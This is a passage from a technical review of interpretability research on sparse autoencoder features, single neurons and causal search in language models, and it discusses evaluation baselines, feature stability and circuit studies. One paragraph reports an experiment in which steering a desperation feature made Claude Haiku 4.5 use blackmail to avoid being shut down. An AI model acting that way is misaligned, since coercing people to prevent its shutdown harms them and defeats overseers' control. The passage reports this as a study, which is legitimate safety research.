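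The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. Its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn up to 37 degrees from its starting position. Training can therefore turn a direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one into 0.8 times the starting direction plus 0.6 times the meaningful one. The result still has length one, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its cosine with the meaningful direction is 0.6. This is far more than the cosine of about 0.02 that is typical for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. A direction can be useful without having a cosine of 0.8 with a feature, although Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random direction has practically no chance of starting that close to any given feature.

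Their results suggest that small turns matter. When they raised the required cosine to 0.95, which still allows a turn of up to 18 degrees, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69 and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68. With the same kind of random directions held fixed, explained variance was 0.43 and the editing score was 0.56.

In both decoder baselines, the encoder is still trained. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, so freezing the decoder tests them only indirectly. Freezing the encoder tests them more directly, and that baseline did worse. Its best probing feature scored 0.64, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability. Surprisingly, though, random activation patterns still gave some readable features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some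 will match a concept by chance.

The experiment shows that good scores on these tests don't establish that an SAE has found the network's features. Korznikov and colleagues describe it as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. But they also make a stronger claim, that TopK's success on artificial data does not carry over to real models, because its frozen versions score nearly as well as the fully trained one on real models. This doesn't follow, because TopK could have found the true features even if these tests can't confirm it.

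### Random networks

Another null baseline randomises the language model and trains the SAE normally. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took models from Pythia, an open language model family, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then had a language model use a feature's description to judge whether the right tokens were marked in a text.

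The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. Interpretable features can therefore appear without the network having learned anything, but only if tokens have consistent vectors. Similarly, recurring letters produced recurring activity in the untrained recurrent networks discussed earlier.

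Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. An SAE may describe a random network correctly, since it still passes information about its tokens from layer to layer. But a readable description and a high score are not evidence that a feature is part of a computation the model learned.

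### Different sizes and different seeds

If SAE features are the network's own units, they should not depend much on how the researcher sets up the SAE. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity using SAEs of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2.

One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to insert features from a larger dictionary into it. If the reconstruction improves, the inserted feature adds something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the feature duplicates information the smaller dictionary already represented. In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller one. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE made larger errors on texts that contained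 the phrase.

To test whether SAE features are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. The second SAE represented each direction with about four of its own 2,304 features. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

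The Einstein direction is similar to several others, but this doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from them or that later layers read them separately. The second SAE left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained and has the same bias towards sparse descriptions as the first. The evidence that the units change with dictionary size is stronger. Chess players' chunks changed similarly when experimenters replaced the wooden chessboard with a computer.

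The features an SAE learns also depend on its random seed, which is arbitrary, unlike its size, which is chosen deliberately. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between the two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama-3-8B, where each SAE had 131,000 features.

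Across nine SAEs trained from different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good descriptions, so a single run misses features that a researcher would have considered interpretable. SAEs with larger dictionaries overlapped less, longer training increased the overlap, and ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs. Consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because SAEs that learned "blue square" from every seed would still describe the network wrongly.

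In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defence of SAE features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The average was about 75%, higher than Paulo and Belrose found, though the newer study used a smaller dictionary and compared only decoder directions. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never.

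Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much stable and unstable features mattered by deleting features from the reconstruction, putting the result back into GPT-2 and measuring how well it predicted the next token. Deleting unstable features made little difference, even when they deleted four times as many to compensate for these features being active less often. Deleting stable features did much more damage. Unstable features also tended to concern spelling and punctuation. Descriptions of 39% of them mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features.

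Although the individual unstable directions changed from run to run, together they covered much the same region of activation space. A classifier that could pick out unstable directions in one run worked about as well in another. This looks like the problem of the rotated axes, in which many pairs of directions describe the same plane equally well. The runs may therefore differ partly in how they divide a region that they all find. That region could be a functional unit even if no single direction inside it is one.

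The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE learns. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma, reconstruction was close to the reference even at 5 million vectors, but only 2.2% of the features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. The share rose to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. A ReLU SAE reached 47.3%.

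These runs probably started from the same seed, because two of the three pairs of matched features that Ghosh and colleagues publish occupy the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with different seeds. Different seeds would presumably lower the figures. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will eventually agree under conditions that include all the best solutions containing the same features. The studies of seeds and sizes give reasons to doubt that this condition holds.

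### Features that fail to activate

Researchers usually describe a feature from the texts that activate it, but those texts don't show which similar texts fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on new texts similar to those that already activate it. To measure this, they gave a language model 15 activating examples, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the feature.

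They applied this to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Most of the features they could test did well, but of 1,347 with very good interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know where the texts came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. Poor imitations by the language model therefore do not explain the failures.

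Tian and colleagues could test only about a fifth of the features they sampled. They excluded features that were too rare or needed more context than a short snippet provides, so sensitivity may be lower across the full dictionary. Average sensitivity fell with dictionary size, from 0.92–0.94 for 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 for a million. One known cause is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one. A feature for mathematics may not activate on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active and the sparsity penalty discourages using both.

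Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, attribute low sensitivity to a different setting, the number of features (k) that a TopK SAE keeps active at once. They paraphrased texts and checked whether features stayed active. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues had found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. The studies used different kinds of text and grouped features differently, so it is hard to say why they disagree.

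Huang and colleagues explain why paraphrasing a text can make a feature switch off. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest-scoring features. With a larger k, the scores around the cut-off are closer together, and a slight change in wording can move a feature across it. Features just above the cut-off dropped out on 94% of paraphrases, while those furthest above it dropped out on 0.6%. The language model has no such cut-off at that point, so its activation vector may hardly change when the SAE drops a feature, and later layers may still have the information. In some cases the feature should switch off, because a rare feature may track the exact wording that the paraphrase replaced.

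### The most dominant features

Most evaluations weight all features equally, although a few features account for a disproportionate share of the activity. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) defines a feature's dominance on an input as its strength divided by the total strength of all active features. Across more than 600 SAEs, with dictionaries of thousands of features, the ten most frequently active features typically made up 7.8% of this total.

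Zhang and Wang also changed the interpretability test. A language model receives a feature's description and three texts that activate the feature weakly, moderately and strongly, and has to put the texts in order. Random guessing would be right one time in six. The model got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

The gap is only 2.3 percentage points. It was nearly six points for BatchTopK SAEs, but Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed a small, nonsignificant difference in the opposite direction. Dominant features were less interpretable in 65% of the SAEs. The result contradicts the natural expectation that the strongest features would be the clearest, but it does not show that an SAE's most important features are unreadable. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as contributing most to the model's computation, but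 they measured each feature's share of activity inside the SAE, and a strongly active feature can have little effect on later layers.

Dominant features also had more near-duplicates, about 1.6 times as many as the average active feature. Zhang and Wang examined one such pair in Pythia-160M. One feature was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". They were almost never active together, but their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activations at places where neither feature was active, both raised the model's score for the word "aim" by similar amounts. Their overall effects on the output were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

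These two features activate on different texts, but their downstream effects suggest that they may be one direction that the SAE has split by context. The evidence covers only one pair of features and one family of prompts, but it concerns how the model uses a feature, unlike the similarity and interpretability scores.

### Whether later layers use the features

The usual way to test an SAE against the model's behaviour is to replace an activation vector with its reconstruction and measure how well the model still predicts text. Later layers receive only the sum of the features, so any dictionary that gives the same sum scores equally well. Testing individual features requires changing them separately.

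Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), preliminary notes from the company that makes Claude, includes such a test. It mainly uses features from cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward networks instead of rebuilding activations. In one example, a model answers "Green" when asked for the colour of grass. Two of its active features seem to represent green, and they respond to similar texts and directly promote similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

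The researchers then used the weights, adjusted for how often each pair of features was active together, to estimate which later features each one was connected to. The feature with no effect on the grass question was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which web pages use to specify colours. The other was connected to features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". This suggested that the first feature should matter when the model needs a colour code. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally gave 00FF00, but suppressing that feature changed the answer to 0000FF, which is blue.

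To see whether connections help in general, the researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing exactly one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. On the scale below, 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

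| Information given about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing. This is not surprising, because the researchers chose groups of features that looked alike, but it shows that a description of when a feature is active can fail to identify its effect. Connections helped modestly. In a group of four, they would move the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. With only ten groups, even this improvement is uncertain. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like those a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

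Another example comes from a test in which an AI model can use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises that it is being tested and refuses. Researchers strengthened several features related to desperation, but only one made the model resort to blackmail. That feature was also the only one connected to features about acting on desperation rather than discussing it.

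The colour-code result is the best evidence here that a feature has a specific role, because the connections predicted an effect on a new prompt and the prediction could have failed. It still doesn't show that later layers use the feature as a single unit. The experimenters described the connections in terms of other features from the same dictionary, so if the method had split or merged the network's real units, the features at both ends of a connection could be wrong. To show that a "blue square" feature is a single unit, researchers would need to show that later layers cannot use colour and shape separately.

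### The case for using features anyway

Many SAE researchers do not claim that the features are unique. Paulo and Belrose call them a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

The main advantage of SAEs on this view is that they can find patterns nobody has thought of. Probes and population averaging need a researcher to name the concept in advance. Leask and colleagues note that an early SAE had a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, that feature split into three: one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Few people would have thought to look for those categories. Once an SAE has suggested a pattern, researchers can test it with labelled examples and interventions that don't depend on the dictionary.

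Features can also help with circuit analysis, which traces how activity in one layer produces activity in later layers and eventually an answer. Two dictionaries might give different accounts of the same computation that both correctly predict the effects of an experimenter's changes. Such accounts need to be accurate but not unique. The finding that stable features carry most of the effect on predictions supports using features in this way. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features that recurred across many runs, and these reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs.

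This defence is convincing for exploration, where missing a feature means losing an opportunity and a follow-up experiment can expose a false feature. It is weaker for circuits. An account that uses "blue square" and "red square" may correctly predict the effect of every deletion, yet give no reason to expect that changing how the network processes red would affect circles as well as squares.

Other uses need more than the defence offers. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope of listing every feature in a model to verify, for example, that it will never lie. That requires a complete dictionary, and in tests where researchers already knew which features existed, SAEs did worst on the rare ones. Someone using a feature to warn of a behaviour can accept an incomplete dictionary but needs the feature to be active whenever the behaviour occurs, which a high interpretability score does not ensure.

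As Huang and colleagues note, recent work has traced circuits through individual neurons instead of SAE features. Researchers can study neurons without first training a dictionary.

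## Single neurons

Neurons are part of a network's architecture, so researchers can study them without the random seeds, dictionary sizes and reconstruction errors that make sparse autoencoder (SAE) features hard to trust. Most researchers nevertheless set neurons aside for several years before several groups argued in 2026 for returning to them.

The main objection was polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes two discouraging results from 2023. In one, Anthropic researchers rated how well they could understand the neurons of a small language model, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis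 about it. In the other, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, lists two further objections. Models seem to change how they represent a concept from one layer to the next, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. Recalling a single fact also seems to involve many neurons.

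### Privileged bases

A language model's neurons are in its feed-forward networks, also called MLPs. In the Llama 3 models, the MLP uses two sets of weights to compute two numbers for each neuron, a gate g and a value u. The neuron's activation is

h = g σ(g) u,

where σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If g is strongly negative, h is close to zero whatever u is. A third set of weights, the down-projection, turns all the activations into the MLP's output,

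m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … ,

which the model adds to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore contributes a multiple of one fixed vector, wᵢ.

A basis is a choice of axes, and it is privileged if the network treats those axes differently from rotated ones. Applying a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately makes a basis privileged. For example, a ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same vector is (1.41, 2.83), which a ReLU would leave unchanged because both coordinates are positive. Rotating the axes before a nonlinear function therefore changes what the network computes, whereas rotating the state of the recurrent network in the chunking experiments left every prediction the same.

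Privileged axes are a reason to expect meaningful units along the neuron axes, but they don't guarantee them, because the neuron that responds to both cats and cars also has a privileged axis.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

A circuit is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a model's behaviour on a task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B.

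The model had to choose the right verb form in four kinds of sentence. After "The parents" it should prefer "are" to "is". After "The athlete that the managers like" it should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. Arora and colleagues paired each sentence with one that switched the subject between singular and plural, which also changed the correct verb form. For each kind of sentence, they used 300 pairs to choose a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

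They measured m, the score the model gives the correct verb minus the score it gives the other form. To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation over the dataset and measured m again. They also did the reverse, ablating the circuit and leaving the other units, written C̄, to work normally. If M is the whole model and ∅ means that all the units are ablated, then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

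completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)],

with each m averaged over the test sentences. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with all units ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit working and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 3.6/4 = 0.9 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. The second score guards against backups, since m would stay high without the circuit if other units could do the same job.

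Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or about 459,000, and Arora and colleagues treat each neuron at each token position as a separate unit. Ablating the units one at a time would take too long, so the researchers estimated each unit's effect from gradients, which measure how much m changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. They first used integrated gradients, which moves a unit's activation in steps from its value on the partner sentence to its value on the original and averages the gradient along the way. The circuit consists of the units with the highest estimates.

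Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down-projection, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute the reduction to the privileged basis. One neuron's vector wᵢ can have nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit built from output coordinates may need thousands of them to reproduce that neuron's effect. Since the output is a weighted sum of the activations, the choice of axes probably explains much of the difference. A random rotation of the activations would be a closer comparison because it would also keep the number of coordinates the same.

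With integrated gradients, SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. RelP, another way of estimating effects, closed the gap. It treats three quantities as constants when computing gradients: the attention pattern, which determines how much each position takes from the others; the factor that normalises the residual stream; and σ(g) in each neuron. It also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. If a = 2 and b = 3, then ab = 6, but multiplying each number by its gradient credits each with 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients makes the credits add up to 6. RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients here needed ten.

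With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching the SAE features. The simplifications affect only which neurons are chosen, because Arora and colleagues tested the circuits on the original model. Neurons also gave small circuits when the method measured each activation against zero instead of using the partner sentences.

The connections between neurons are much harder to summarise. Starting from the 1,000 neurons with the highest estimates, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

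### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied a task with an intermediate step. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, Austin. Anthropic researchers had used learned features to trace this reasoning in another model, and Arora and colleagues looked for it in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

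Their method picked out 257 neurons, after they excluded 12 by hand. They used automatically written descriptions to select 23 neurons and sort them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the activations changed the model's first choice of answer for every group except the state group, even though that group's descriptions fitted the task as well as the others did.

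The six groups match those Anthropic found, but Arora and colleagues knew those groups when they chose 9% of the neurons by their descriptions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn about such searches in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans tested many regions without correcting for chance and found some in a dead salmon that appeared to respond to human emotions. They add that even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The steering results make chance an unlikely explanation for the Texas circuit, but they don't show what the other 234 neurons do.

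A test of one "say a capital" neuron is more convincing because it covered all 50 questions in the dataset. In most of them, scaling the neuron between zero and twice its normal activation could change the model's first choice from the capital to the state. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence that the step from state to capital happens inside the network. The neuron itself may only make the model answer with a capital rather than a state. It adds the same vector for every question, so it cannot supply "Austin" for one and a different city for another.

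### What a small circuit leaves open

The subject-verb results can't establish that neurons are the network's functional units, because SAE features do about as well on the same test and also give small, faithful circuits. Neurons have the advantage of reproducing the layer exactly, while an SAE leaves an error that Arora and colleagues had to allow into the circuit as a separate unit.

Even a circuit with perfect scores may be made of the wrong units. Suppose two neurons have activations of 2 and 3, and each adds its activation times the same vector w to the residual stream. Later layers receive 5w. A circuit containing both neurons could have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, but later computation uses only the sum of their activations. Changing the activations to 4 and 1 would have no effect downstream.

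In every MLP in Llama 3.1 8B, the down-projection turns 14,336 activations into 4,096 numbers, so there are at least 10,240 independent ways to change the activations without changing the output. Many of these changes would produce combinations of activations that never occur in practice. If only a few neurons are strongly active at once, later layers may still be able to distinguish their contributions. But the privileged basis belongs to the step that computes the activations, and later layers receive a sum of the neurons' contributions.

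The test is also narrow. It measures the preference between two forms of one verb, and mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the information that a verb should come next. Arora and colleagues ablated only one kind of activity at a time, so attention still worked normally when they tested the neuron circuit. The 200 neurons are enough to choose between "is" and "are" with the rest of the model in place.

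### One main job

Cammarata makes a more general case for neurons, based on what they respond to. Because u can be positive or negative, a neuron can push the residual stream in either direction along its vector. Cammarata calls the positive and negative activations the neuron's two poles and examines them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

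These numbers depend on how strong an activation must be to count, and on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata thinks most mixed responses arise because a neuron's job grows during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The models, tools and criteria all differed from those behind the 1.7% figure from 2023, so the contrast doesn't measure progress. Counting poles separately also makes neurons look cleaner, because a neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. A history of growth explains why "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron, but it doesn't show that later layers treat them as one thing. The neuron adds the same vector for both, so later layers can tell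 them apart only by using other neurons.

Cammarata's reinterpretation of an older result bears more directly on whether networks use the units we extract. In 2019, Chris Olah and Cammarata found a circuit in the image model InceptionV1 in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature across those neurons for later neurons to read, and the circuit became a standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. If so, the distributed car feature was an extracted unit that the network never used. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to its architecture. In a version with the same size and training data but newer design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

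*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, defines a neuron's role by the circuits it takes part in: which earlier neurons activate it and how later ones use its output. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

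They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given only a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since a description that is much too broad would also pass. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that such a replacement could repair. This result links a description to what the neuron contributes to the model, which most interpretability scores don't do.

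### From one task to whole predictions

Tigges and colleagues argue that neurons are sparse as well as readable. Their model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, the experts. When they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether this holds elsewhere. For each of 23 open models, the study found how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

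The Goodfire figure also leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% with a more efficient ranking. In two other models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how each model assigns tokens to experts. The study had not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

An eight-billion-weight model in IBM's Granite family needed about 170,000 neurons per token, while 200 were enough for subject-verb agreement in a Llama model of the same size. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because inneratom-ai kept the neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero, while Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect and set the rest to their averages. But most of the difference is probably because the Granite test had to preserve next-token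 prediction, and choosing between two verb forms is only a tiny part of that.

These results are compatible with each neuron being readable, but they mean that a complete account of a single prediction could involve hundreds of thousands of readable parts. Average prediction error may also hide rare but important behaviour. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems no one has seen yet. A neuron needed for one dangerous behaviour could be among the 92% that Tigges and colleagues removed with almost no loss of performance on ordinary text.

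### What a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is active both when a prompt concerns a password-cracking tool and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". The neuron is polysemantic by the usual standard, and the automatic description of what activates it does not mention John.

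The researchers read a neuron's vector with the J-lens. This method averages the effects of small changes over many token positions to estimate what a direction in the residual stream contributes to the model's later output. They checked their readings by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

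The first result only rules out a neuron adding several concepts "at once", so a neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. The result for facts counters the claim that distributed knowledge must be unreadable, but it also suggests that a fact's functional unit, if it has one, is a group of neurons. The J-lens is also imperfect. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that noise from some token positions corrupts its average, and had developed an improved version.

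Averaging also assumes that a vector has much the same effect everywhere. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that produced four different behaviours when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so ordinary neurons may not behave this way. But the results show that later layers can respond to a vector's size, or to a combination of vectors, in ways that reading each neuron separately would miss.

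Neurons can be useful even if they are not the network's functional units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding these neurons' vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did.

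### Attention and the residual stream

The argument from privileged bases applies only to the MLPs. No nonlinear function acts on the residual stream's coordinates one by one, so we can rotate the stream and adjust the surrounding weights without changing any prediction, as with the recurrent network's state. Normalisation does not prevent this, because a rotation preserves a vector's length and we can merge the model's fixed scaling of each coordinate into the weights that follow.

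Caples and Neuhaus describe how some coordinates vary much more in scale than theory predicts. Anthropic researchers had earlier traced this, by elimination, to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Training can therefore favour certain axes even though the finished network would work equally well without them. However, a large coordinate is not necessarily meaningful.

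Attention is a mixed case. Each attention head uses a nonlinear function to compute its own pattern of which positions to read from, so the division into heads is not arbitrary. But the values a head copies from those positions have no privileged axes, because the weights that write the head's output can undo a rotation of them. RelP treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it ignores any effect a neuron has by changing where a head reads from. This could matter in "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to take the verb's number from "athlete", not "managers".

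Neurons also connect to one another through the residual stream. If an earlier neuron writes the vector w and a later one reads along the direction r, the direct connection between them has strength r · w. With hundreds of thousands of neurons writing to 4,096 dimensions, most of these products will not be exactly zero, even for unrelated neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, call such connections interference weights when they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that two units that are never active together can have a large connection, which suggests a role it doesn't have. Such misleading connections would be a problem even with a perfect set of units.

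Turner and colleagues still regard neurons as polysemantic. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, disagrees about neurons but agrees that the residual stream is compressed. The paper argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference, that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression, and that the burden of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefit. It also cites a Goodfire method for dividing up a network's weights, which found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons. That count depends on how the method defines a component, so it is weaker support than the argument about interference.

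If Linsefors is right, a neuron can be the correct unit for describing what an MLP computes, while the residual stream needs a different description. The residual stream's architecture doesn't indicate which directions to use, so researchers have to choose them by another criterion, such as what happens when they replace the activity along a direction.

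## Subspaces found by causal search

In causal search, researchers choose directions by replacing the activity along them and observing the effect. They write down a simple algorithm that could solve the network's task, then look for parts of the network that behave like the algorithm's variables. Each part found this way has a stated role from the start, whereas researchers still have to work out the role of a sparse feature or a neuron after finding it.

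This approach is based on causal abstraction, a theory that defines when a simple algorithm accurately summarizes a more complicated system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes patching, sparse autoencoders, circuit analysis and steering in the same terms, so problems with the theory's main test may affect those methods too.

### Swapping a variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a task that psychologists devised to test relational reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, (w, x) and (y, z), and the answer is true if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm computes two intermediate variables, L for whether w equals x and R for whether y equals z, and returns true when L and R agree.

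On the input (A, A, B, C), called the base, L is true and R is false, so the answer is false. On a second input (D, E, F, F), called the source, L is false and R is true, so the answer is again false. If we run the algorithm on the base but give L its value from the source, L and R are both false and the answer becomes true.

If some part of the network plays the role of L, copying that part's activity from the source run into the base run should change the answer to true. Neither input has that answer on its own, so copying the source's answer would not produce this result. Researchers call this kind of patching an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short, is the share of input pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the swap.

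### Distributed alignment search

Early applications looked for groups of neurons to swap. Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show how this can miss a variable. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer true only if both are 1. Its hidden values are

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers true if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. The input (1, 1) gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the network gets this case right. It also gets the other three right.

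Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Swapping the first input's value should make the answer true. The base has hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and copying h₁ from the source gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low. But the hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so the first input's value lies along a direction that combines both neurons. If we rotate the hidden values back, swap the first coordinate and rotate forward again, we get exactly the hidden values for (1, 1), and the answer is true.

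Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. In the simplest case it learns one direction v of length one, and the swap changes the base vector to

h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v.

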